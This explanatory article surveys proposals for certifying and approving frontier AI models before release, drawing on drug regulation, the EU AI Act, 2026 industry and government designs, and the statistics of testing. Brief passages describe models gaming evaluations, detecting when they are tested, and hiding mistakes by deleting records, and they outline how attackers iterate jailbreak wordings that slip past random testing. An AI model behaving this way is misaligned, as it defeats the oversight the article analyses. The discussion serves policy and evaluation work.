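# Certification and Approval of AI Models Before Release: Safety Gains, Delay and False Assurance

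## What certifying an AI model means and what is disputed

Certification of an AI model is a statement by a body other than the developer that the model, or the developer's way of working, meets a stated standard. An approval regime is stricter because a developer may not release a model until an authority has seen test results and given permission. Regulators have long required this kind of approval for aircraft and medicines, but most AI models have reached the public on their developer's word alone. Since 2023, legislators, companies and researchers have argued over whether that should change for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Supporters of outside checks expect them to keep dangerous models off the market and make developers test more. Critics expect them to cause delay, create misplaced confidence, and lead developers to do only what the rules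 require.

What a certifier can check depends on how developers make and release a model. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. The developer then trains it further, largely on people's ratings of its answers, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Testing overlaps with this second stage. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, wrote that OpenAI, the company he runs, spent more than six months evaluating and improving its GPT-4 model before release, and that outside experts probed it for harmful output, a practice known as red teaming. Developers release a model to small groups first and then larger ones, and they keep changing it and its safeguards as they see how people use it. The version an outside body examined may therefore differ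 slightly from the one people are using a few months later. A company can make these changes, or withdraw the model, if it runs the model on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published for download.

### Who looks, and who can stop the release

People in this debate use the terms sign-off, audit, certification, approval and licence loosely. Following one model through all five shows how they differ. Suppose a fictional company, Saltmarsh, has trained a model called Tern and wants to sell it.

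| | Who looks | At what | Against which standard | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | Saltmarsh's own safety staff | Tern's test results | Saltmarsh's safety framework: its own written rules for testing models and for what it will do if one proves dangerous | Saltmarsh's management |
| Audit | An outside firm | Saltmarsh's controls, for example whether the promised tests took place | The safety framework, or a published audit standard | Saltmarsh's management; the auditor can only report |
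| Voluntary certification | An independent certifier | Tern, a product built on it, or Saltmarsh's process | A published standard | Saltmarsh's management; the certifier can only withhold the certificate |
| Approval regime | A public authority, or testers it authorises | Tern's test results | Safety requirements set by law or by the authority | The authority |
| Licence | A licensing agency | Saltmarsh's fitness to develop or release such models | The conditions of the licence | The agency, which can also revoke the licence later |

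Saltmarsh signs off in every row, since no outside body orders a company to release anything. The rows differ in whether someone else can veto the release.

Certification ends in a pass or a fail, and a favourable decision under an approval regime is also called a pass. The certifier typically announces a pass with a mark or label, according to *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. The certifier usually needs accreditation, which means that a national body has checked the certifier itself. An audit, unlike certification, can give a graded result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for instance, sets out checks on a whole developer with graded levels of assurance.

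The distinction between approval and licensing is unclear. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, treats mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing. But a licence can cover a company instead of a single model, and it can apply much earlier than release. OpenAI told NTIA that developers could need a licence to create highly capable models. SaferAI, a non-profit, wanted developers to do most of the risk assessment before training starts.

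The standard is the hardest entry in the table to fill in for a real model. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that no major regulatory framework sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. It proposes that a public authority set a tolerable probability of failure, δ, and a range of disturbances to the system's inputs, ε. The developer would then have to show, by statistical testing, that the system fails no more often than δ when its inputs vary within ε. The paper's worked example is automatic emergency braking in cars, where failure is fairly easy to define. It leaves the problem open for general-purpose models. The Schwartz Reisman Institute had a more basic complaint, that early drafts of AI management standards described how a company should make decisions without settling whether the aim was safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit.

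### Model, product and process

Tern could carry three different kinds of certificate. One could cover the model, certifying, for example, that in testing Tern refused nearly every request for help with a cyberattack. Another could cover a product, such as an appointment assistant that a hospital has built on Tern and connected to its patient records. A third could cover Saltmarsh's process, meaning its procedures for finding risks, assigning responsibility and keeping records.

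A pass on one is weak evidence about the others. The hospital has given Tern data and powers that the model's testers never saw. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) makes the general argument that most evaluation measures a model's outputs in controlled settings, while the outcomes people care about depend on access controls, the organisation's procedures and the safeguards around the model. Conversely, the appointment assistant may be safe because a receptionist confirms every booking, but that doesn't show what Tern would do for a hacker with open access.

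Process certificates are probably the easiest to misread. The main standard for them is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers how an organisation plans, runs and reviews its work with AI. A certificate attests that the organisation has a documented, audited process for dealing with AI risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that it does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) adds that the standard assigns no technical security levels to a system's components. Whether a model is dangerous does not depend only on how careful the company is.

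European law separates the approval of an AI system from the certification of the organisation behind it. Under the EU's AI Act, a system in a "high-risk" category must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) lists the steps in order: assessment, entry in an EU database, a signed declaration of conformity, then sale. Authorities monitor the market afterwards, and a system that changes substantially must be assessed again. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not satisfy any of these requirements, because it describes an organisation rather than a system. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes that standards bodies run the two evaluations jointly and issue two certificates.

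Legislators face the same three-way choice when they decide what a law should cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a long-running dispute over whether to regulate models or uses. They instead favor rules that apply to the large developers themselves.

### From the Senate hearing of 2023 to the calls of 2026

The public argument took shape on 16 May 2023, when a US Senate subcommittee questioned three witnesses. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records Altman asking for a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and specific tests that a model must pass before deployment. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, preferred a system closer to that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines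 in the United States. Developers would make a safety case, outside scientists would judge it, and an agency would monitor models after release and could recall them. Christina Montgomery of IBM thought government should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, though under pressure from Senator Lindsey Graham she conceded that some tools might need a licence. Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover so vast a technology. Altman answered that he had future systems in mind, not the models of 2023. BigDATAwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) reported both disdain and applause for licensing outside the hearing.

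In March 2024 the developer Anthropic argued for outside testing in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy*. Two days later the NTIA published its own account, drawn partly from public comments. It judged mandatory certification of all AI systems impractical. It reported that some commenters strongly supported a licence, or at least a deep review, before the deployment of high-risk foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. It also noted the worry that a licence protects established companies. Engine, which represents start-ups, called such a licence a "regulatory moat". The agency said only that the benefits of proof before release had to be balanced against easy entry to the market.

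Opinion then moved away from requiring approval before release. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). That year California passed SB 53, a disclosure law that requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, later wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that his company had backed disclosure first because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. A detailed law, he argued, would probably have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers.

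The idea of requiring permission to release AI models returned in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held it back from general release. A White House adviser spoke of making developers prove that advanced systems are safe, as drug makers must do for medicines. The executive order that followed on 2 June included a clause, quoted by the think tank Center for American Progress, stating that it authorised no mandatory licensing. The government nonetheless cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable 5 that month.

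Amodei's June essay called for the federal government to have the power to block releases. In July, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its review would be voluntary at first, and passing it would later become compulsory. OpenAI's plan would require a government evaluation but would not let the evaluator stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised that limit. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that the heads of the three companies agreed on targeting only the most powerful models but disagreed over whether government alone should make the final decision.

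In September, California's governor signed a bill setting standards for independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check AI developers. In November, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for an international authority modelled on drug control, according to Libnanews' *AI*. A week later, in *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defended an alternative in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government checks their claims. They warn that a government may entrench rules that do not work if it acts early, but may leave people exposed if it waits.

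### Five claims in dispute

The value of certification depends on whether tests before release detect danger. Marcus argued in 2023 that somebody outside the company should examine a product before a hundred million people start using it, and that qualified reviewers could ask, for example, whether it opens new routes for cyberattacks. Sceptics answer that the danger often appears only in use. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the NTIA that checks before deployment may not capture how a system behaves afterwards in particular settings, and *Closing the AI Trust Gap* adds that models are increasingly able to game their own evaluations. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, raised a different problem in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, complaining that in June 2026 nobody, including the administration, knew what requirements a model had to meet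 to be released.

Another dispute is over how a pass affects the people who hear of it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute compares certification with the training and accreditation of restaurant staff: customers cannot inspect the kitchen, so they rely on someone who has. On this view, a pass gives buyers accurate information and lets careful developers stand out. The opposing fear is false assurance, in which a pass raises confidence beyond what the test justifies and people take more risk or less care. A process certificate would have this effect if buyers mistook it for a safety certificate. So would testing for show, a risk California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raised in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

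People disagree about whether certifiers can be kept honest. Bauer-Kahan had heard evaluators say they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared the problem to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Those who think the problem can be solved want companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, or want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. With government certifiers, the concern is political influence and concentrated power. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, expects technical decisions to become political once release needs permission, and Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*,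 says a licensing regime would concentrate power too much. Amodei accepts the danger and asks for safeguards against favouritism.

Supporters also say that outside rules raise developers' own effort. Graham said at the 2023 hearing that a company that can lose its licence has a reason to do things right. Hassabis, in an interview quoted in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, expects companies to want the prestige of the "frontier" label, which brings a model in for testing. The opposite prediction is crowding out, in which developers do less voluntary safety work because an outside rule has taken its place. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Amodei, who supports binding rules, has a related worry. He says that under Anthropic's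 own voluntary framework, requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of compliance effort while large risks went unlisted.

The last dispute is about delay. Castro contrasts AI development cycles of months with the five to nine years that US safety reviews of new aircraft take, and argues that foreign and freely downloadable models would reach users anyway, so American companies would bear the burden for little gain in safety. The International Center for Law and Economics warned the NTIA that requiring permission could slow even the correction of errors in products already on sale. Supporters reply that the wait can be short, 30 days at most in Hassabis's scheme, and that OpenAI chose to spend six months on GPT-4 without any law requiring it. They also argue that acting late does harm. Marcus told the senators that government had moved too slowly on social media, and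 that many bad decisions became permanent in the meantime.

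## How approval before release is meant to work

Most people who want approval for AI models have the approval of medicines in mind. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the FDA's system and considers whether it would suit frontier models. It defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a step, such as selling a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether to allow that step.

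Many rules that look like approval either require testing or let an official refuse permission, but don't do both. President Biden's executive order of 2023 made developers of certain large models report test results to the government, but it didn't let anyone block a release because of them. An official can refuse an ordinary business licence, but usually learns nothing about whether the product is safe. Carpenter and Ezell think testing and the power to refuse strengthen each other. A regulator can dictate how firms run their trials because it won't decide without the results, and firms that must meet a higher standard than their own have a reason to test more.

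### From first trial to withdrawal

For a medicine in the United States, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The firm tests the molecule on animals and then, once it has the status of an investigational new drug, on people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity in people without the disease. Phases II and III look at safety and effectiveness in patients. The regulator sees results on about the same schedule as the firm, though in less detail.
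2. The firm submits a dossier with the trial data, manufacturing data and a proposed label.
3. The regulator decides from the dossier whether the firm may sell the drug.
4. After approval, the regulator watches for trouble through inspections, databases and reports of adverse events. It often orders further trials, and it can ask for new warnings on the label.
5. If the drug turns out to be too dangerous, the regulator can take it off the market.

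Most of the cost of drug approval comes from the trials, not the decision. Monitoring after approval is the weakest stage. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count by Moore and Furberg of the follow-up studies that firms had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, firms had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments. An AI approval system copied from the one for drugs would depend most on monitoring, because developers keep changing their models after approval, while a drug's molecule stays the same.

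### Six conditions, and how frontier models measure up

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make this system workable for medicines:

- Regulators can identify the product.
- They can identify the firms.
- Tests exist that measure the risk.
- Regulators can see whether firms have carried out the tests.
- They can see when somebody develops a new product.
- The structure of the industry, and the professions around it, make all of this easier.

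The medicine a pharmacist sells is the same molecule that was tested in the trial, but customers can change an AI model after it is approved. Suppose Saltmarsh, the fictional developer, wins approval for Tern. One customer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the customer's own data, and another connects it to a web browser and lets it run code. Either change may affect how dangerous it is. If the regulator treats every change as a new product, it will never finish its reviews, but if it ignores them all, its approval will soon apply to a version nobody uses. Changes also make it harder to combine evidence. A regulator can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took the same molecule, but it is much less clear what it can learn about other versions of Tern from an accident with one customer's version.

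Carpenter and Ezell mention research into models that resist modification, but leave open how much it can help. Proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI instead rely on triggers for new reports or evaluations. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would require a new public report whenever a developer releases a model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. OpenAI's blueprint, from the same month, calls for thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, but doesn't specify them.

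Approval before release can also come too late. A failed drug left on a shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a thief can copy the weights of a model that its developer never released. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval earlier, for large training runs or the data centres that host them. Anthropic's answer is to require strong security throughout development, which seems less intrusive but lets the company decide whether to train.

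Identifying the firms is easier, at least for now. The Institute for Security and Technology put the number of frontier developers at roughly five in June 2026. Carpenter and Ezell expect the cost of training to keep the number small, though they note that more efficient algorithms, or cheap improvements made after training, could let smaller organisations develop frontier models too. They worry more about the businesses that use the models. A hospital that builds on Tern decides what data to give it and how closely to monitor it, so a regulator might reasonably want to approve those decisions as well. But the hospital has less expertise than Saltmarsh and may not have access to the information needed for proper tests.

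The most serious objection is that the risks of frontier models are harder to test for than those of medicines. Regulators know that medicines can damage the liver and how to detect the damage, and trials are usually large enough to estimate how often it happens. With frontier models, people can name some possible disasters but can't put a probability on them, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. There may be other disasters that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming with the stress tests that financial regulators run. Stress tests before the 2008 crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

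Suggested ways to improve the evidence include giving testers deeper access to models, studying the models' internal workings, testing them in enclosed environments, and collecting incident reports. Drug regulators have learned to accept stand-in measures, such as tumour shrinkage in place of longer survival, and in some fields most or all new drugs are now approved this way. A capability test for AI is arguably a similar stand-in, since it measures whether a model can help someone design a pathogen, not how many people will die as a result. But it is harder to validate. Doctors can eventually check whether patients whose tumours shrink live longer, while the equivalent check for AI would require data from real engineered pandemics.

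Two years later, in June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that there were still no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of AI), or even cyber and biological capabilities. Carpenter and Ezell warn, however, that being able to imagine the end of the world doesn't by itself justify the strictest possible rule, and that a regulator would also have to consider how people would respond to the danger.

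Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, funders, statisticians and patients, but Saltmarsh could test Tern in its own offices without any outsider knowing. Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways a regulator could be misinformed. It might never learn that a laboratory exists, see only some of the tests, see all of them when the tests themselves miss the danger, or approve a model and never see the modified version. In banking, by comparison, US agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners and follow hundreds of indicators for each large institution every quarter. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell suggest starting with lighter duties to register and report, and learning from them. California's SB 53 and a similar law in New York have since done something like this.

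Concealing a whole new medicine is harder still, since few patients will buy a treatment that no doctor prescribes and no insurer covers. A developer could train a model in secret, but training would take a great deal of computing power, so the owners of large data centres could report unusually large training runs to a regulator. This works only where the regulator has jurisdiction. Developers could move to countries with looser rules, and their models could still cause harm across borders, which is why Carpenter and Ezell think common international standards matter more for AI than for medicines. But they don't think a race to the bottom is inevitable, since European drug regulation used to be laxer than American regulation and became stricter over time.

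The FDA also gets a lot of help from outside the agency. Doctors control prescriptions, courts hear claims from injured patients, and only a manageable number of firms work on any one disease. AI has no equivalent of the prescribing doctor, and its liability rules are still taking shape. Carpenter and Ezell offer no quick remedy. They point out that in medicine, such institutions developed alongside the regulators, and they leave open which ones will emerge for AI.

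They don't rule out approval, but they conclude that the conditions for it may not exist yet. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the US government inspect and remove drugs only after they were on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. As they acknowledge, this history is a flawed guide because the worst harms from AI might come early and be very hard to undo. Supporters of approval worry mostly about those harms, so telling them to wait through several decades of learning does little to address their concern.

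### Four designs from 2026

The designs below differ most in what happens if the reviewer objects, or simply hasn't finished.

| | Anthropic | Hassabis | OpenAI | Hinton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, by developers earning over $500 million a year from AI or spending over $1 billion on AI research | Those above set scores on benchmarks, which the reviewer updates | The most capable; no threshold given | New models; no threshold given |
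| Which risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that worsens these | Cyber, biological and other high-risk areas, plus deception and attempts to evade safeguards | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, self-improvement | All harm, weighed against benefit |
| Who tests | The developer, then an independent evaluator | A standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | A government centre | The developer, which must convince an authority |
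| Who can block | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | The standards body, once passing is compulsory | Nobody | The authority |
| For how long | Until the developer corrects the violation | Review begins up to 30 days before release | No block; release may go ahead if the review is late | Until the evidence is good enough |
| What appeal | Fast court review | None described | None needed | None described |

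Geoffrey Hinton's proposal is the closest to the drug approval system. In a November interview, he said companies should have to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm before they release it, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. A month earlier, he had said that the work behind a drug approval costs about $1 billion and that AI should have at least such a process, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

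His standard is unusual because it counts benefits. A model that helps criminals a little and doctors a great deal could pass, whereas Anthropic's scheme considers only catastrophic risk. His standard also requires the evidence that Carpenter and Ezell found missing, since no one has good statistics on events that have never happened. Hinton would presumably cite thalidomide, the 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects. He argues that it showed why it is wrong to release a product first and rely on lawsuits afterwards. That is a strong argument against waiting for victims, but it doesn't establish what evidence a regulator should accept.

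Amodei prefers the comparison with aviation. His June essay calls for mandatory testing of frontier models by a qualified third party, either a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block or reverse a release. He adds that more powerful systems may eventually resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

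The framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay is milder than the comparison suggests. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified it. Under the framework, a developer publishes test results when it releases a model and a wider risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator, with access to the unredacted report and the developer's most capable models, publishes a review of that report. A government agency reads all this and looks for four kinds of violation:

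- The developer didn't complete or publish the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. These provisions do not clearly require a developer to wait for permission. By Carpenter and Ezell's definition, this looks more like close monitoring with a strong power to withdraw models than like approval, though legislators could make it approval by requiring developers to wait.

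Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency, and leaves legislators to choose among them. The agency might have to sue instead of imposing penalties itself, and its emergency measures might lapse unless a court upheld them. It would have to treat equally capable models alike. Another option would let it act only when one of the four violations had occurred, and not on its own view of the risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary or political decisions. But if a well-qualified evaluator with full access missed a danger that the agency had spotted, the agency would have no grounds to intervene.

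Hassabis proposes something much closer to an approval regime, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American brokers under federal oversight. The AI equivalent would have independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. Once its tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, including those from abroad and those with freely downloadable weights, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Start-ups and universities whose models fall below the benchmark scores would be exempt.

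The body would at first write its tests in consultation with the companies. Later it would build its own and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers. Marcus welcomed the plan in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*. A reader's comment on his post warned that companies that know the protocol in advance will train models to notice when they are being tested. Keeping the questions secret may not do much to prevent this. Hassabis doesn't explain what happens if the body needs more than 30 days, or how a company could challenge a failing result. Both questions would need answers before passing became compulsory.

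OpenAI's blueprint assigns evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them before public release. CAISI would evaluate each model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would then decide for itself what to do, and publish the findings and its response. Federal agencies would refuse to use frontier models that had not been through a recognised evaluation, which would give companies a commercial reason to cooperate.

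This is required testing without a veto, so it falls outside Carpenter and Ezell's definition. The Institute for Security and Technology sees some merit in that, because it avoids putting a single government censor between a company and the public. Its main complaint is that if CAISI lacks the people or equipment to finish on time, the developer may release the model anyway without penalty, so the rule is weakest when the evaluator is busiest. The institute suggests a limited extension instead. It also points out that publishing a warning doesn't prevent a catastrophe and that a later lawsuit doesn't reverse one. This objection seems right for the rare, extreme harms the blueprint mainly addresses, but less serious for ordinary ones.

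In June 2026, Congress showed little sign of going further than OpenAI. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act. It would require incident reports and, by the institute's reading, implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. In a summary of its proposals, Anthropic described the power to block dangerous models as going beyond current law and anything then before Congress.

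A veto could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that AI models produce speech, and that requiring official permission before release sounds like an unconstitutional restraint on speech. It favours voluntary testing, shared standards and quick responses to specific threats. The objection applies to Hinton's scheme and the later stage of Hassabis's, but is much weaker against OpenAI's, in which the government never forbids anything.

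### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act already includes a check before release, called a conformity assessment, but it works differently from drug approval. Carpenter and Ezell class it as a rule about market entry, not as approval regulation. In most cases no authority studies the test data and decides whether the system can be released. Often the company selling the system confirms for itself that the system meets the Act's requirements.

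Who confirms compliance depends on the type of system. One group of high-risk systems covers stand-alone uses in sensitive areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider assesses most of these itself by checking its own quality management and technical documentation. The main exception is biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Their provider must use an outside body unless it has fully applied official European standards or equivalent specifications. The other group is AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery. These systems follow the product's assessment procedure, which involves an outside body only if the product's own rules require one.

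The outside assessors are called notified bodies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, sets out the requirements they must meet. A national authority must check their competence, and other member states and the European Commission can object to their appointment. They must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and they can't sell consultancy that would compromise their judgement. Where the law requires their certificate, they have something close to a veto, even though many are private organisations.

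None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The rules for stand-alone uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment the Commission proposed in 2025 moved them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI inside regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the business federation FEDIL, which lists conformity assessment among the duties affected. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing conformity, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Institute for Security and Technology sees a similar danger in OpenAI's plan, which could set aside state laws before the federal system meant to replace them exists.

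General-purpose models like Tern don't go through conformity assessment. The Act puts extra duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses one if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the same figure that Anthropic uses. Article 55 requires these developers to run up-to-date evaluations, including adversarial tests, and to reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Libnanews notes that developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

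These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Agent Liability EU, and the delay to the high-risk rules didn't affect them. The Commission's AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026, a date Tech Jacks Solutions also lists as unchanged. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but only the developer decides whether to release it. Saltmarsh could therefore launch Tern in Europe without anyone's permission. From December 2027, a company that used Tern to build a tool for screening job applicants would have to complete a conformity assessment before selling the tool, though it could carry out that assessment itself.

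## What a test before release can and cannot show

All the schemes for outside approval depend on someone testing a model and drawing a conclusion from the result. Bad results are usually easy to interpret, but good results, which lead to a release, are much harder.

Testers run three main kinds of test on a frontier model. A capability test measures what the model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it, for example whether it can find an unknown flaw in software. Adversarial testing, which includes red teaming, measures how hard it is to get past the refusals and filters that keep those abilities from criminals. A conduct test puts the model in a simulated situation, perhaps as an assistant in a research department, and records whether it does something harmful that nobody asked for, such as sabotaging the research.

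Suppose Tern, the fictional model from Saltmarsh, does badly on all three. In the capability test, it breaks into a simulated company network, which proves it can do so. But ability alone isn't risk, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues caution in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The risk also depends on who can use Tern and how well real companies defend their networks. In the adversarial test, someone gets past Tern's refusals in two hours, so a determined outsider probably could too. That would matter little if Tern had no dangerous abilities. In the conduct test, Tern deletes a record to hide a mistake. This shows that it will do so in at least one situation, but not how often it would in a real office. A regulator with all three results would have good reason to hold Tern back.

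### What a clean run proves

Now suppose that Tern passes. Testers give it n tasks, drawn at random from the tasks that real users will set, and it never fails. Let p be its true chance of failing on any one task. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

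Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher, a run without failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

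With 100,000 clean trials, the limit is 3 in 100,000. If people then use Tern a billion times, the testers can't rule out any number of failures from zero to 30,000. Few people will care if a failure means giving the wrong opening hours for a shop, but even one failure is too many if it means giving someone working instructions for a nerve agent. The testers would need three billion clean trials to bring the limit down to one failure in a billion uses.

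The same 100,000 trials are very good at ruling out common faults. If Tern failed once in every 10,000 tasks, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 1 in 22,000. Random testing therefore gives strong evidence about everyday reliability but weak evidence about rare disasters, which are the main reason people want approval for frontier models.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't, because testers tend to write a few scenarios and then vary the details. Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), describes a set of conduct tests made up of many similar variants of three core scenarios, and a thousand such variants may provide little more evidence than three independent trials.

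A more serious problem is that some users search for weaknesses. Suppose that one wording in a million gets Tern to explain how to make a nerve agent. A test with 100,000 random wordings has about a 90% chance of missing it, and ordinary users will rarely stumble on it. But an attacker can have software try thousands of wordings, keep the ones that almost work and adjust those. Once he has a wording that works, he can use it whenever he likes and post it online for others. Tern's failure rate with him is then close to 100%. The 3/n limit doesn't cover his requests because it assumes that wordings are chosen at random, as they were in the test.

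Red teamers search for weaknesses as attackers do, so their results are a better guide to what attackers might find than random testing is. But when they find nothing, Saltmarsh has no equivalent of 3/n to report. It learns only that these people didn't find a jailbreak with the time and access they had. After release, everyone who uses the model can look for one.

### Abilities that testers fail to find

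A capability test can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. If Tern breaks into a simulated network once, it can break into that network. If it fails, either it can't or the testers didn't get its best performance.

Ziosi and colleagues write that testers may miss a model's abilities because they give it less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. For example, if Tern succeeds at a task 2% of the time, a test with ten attempts will miss the ability about four times out of five. A criminal who automates 200 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once.

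Safeguards can also hide an ability, because a model that refuses a task scores nothing on it. Testers therefore sometimes turn the safeguards down. OpenAI (2026) said it ran a cyber test called ExploitGym without the filters it uses in its products, and with models that refused less, to estimate the models' greatest possible ability. This measures ability better but makes the test more dangerous.

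The test may also be faulty. Before July 2026, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Investigators later learned that some of the tasks were impossible. Failing an impossible task doesn't show that a model lacks the ability being tested, and a regulator who saw only the total score wouldn't know how many failures were on impossible tasks.

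Even a good measurement of a model's abilities does not establish how much harm it would cause. To find out whether Tern makes a biological attack more likely, researchers would want to compare people who have its help with people who don't. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often do too little of this work. Realistic trials are slow and expensive, they may need many qualified participants, and some would create security risks.

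When testers report that Tern lacks a dangerous ability, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried to find one. The report is reassuring if they had much more skill, time and computing power than the likely attackers. That advantage seems achievable if the attackers are amateurs, but much less so if they are foreign intelligence services.

### The trouble with benchmarks

Much of the evidence on models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators wrongly treat benchmarks like crash tests. If a car withstands a crash at 100 km/h, engineers can expect it to withstand one at a lower speed, because they understand how speed and the car's construction affect the result. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so a model that refuses one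 set of dangerous requests may comply with another set that looks almost the same.

The researchers took 160 dangerous requests in 16 categories from an existing safety benchmark. They wrapped each request in 20 differently worded instructions, without changing what it asked for, and gave every version to 11 models. Some instructions differed only by a capital letter or a punctuation mark. Another AI model judged the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between wordings, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, by as much as 20%. The researchers conclude that approval based on benchmarks "will falsely certify unsafe systems".

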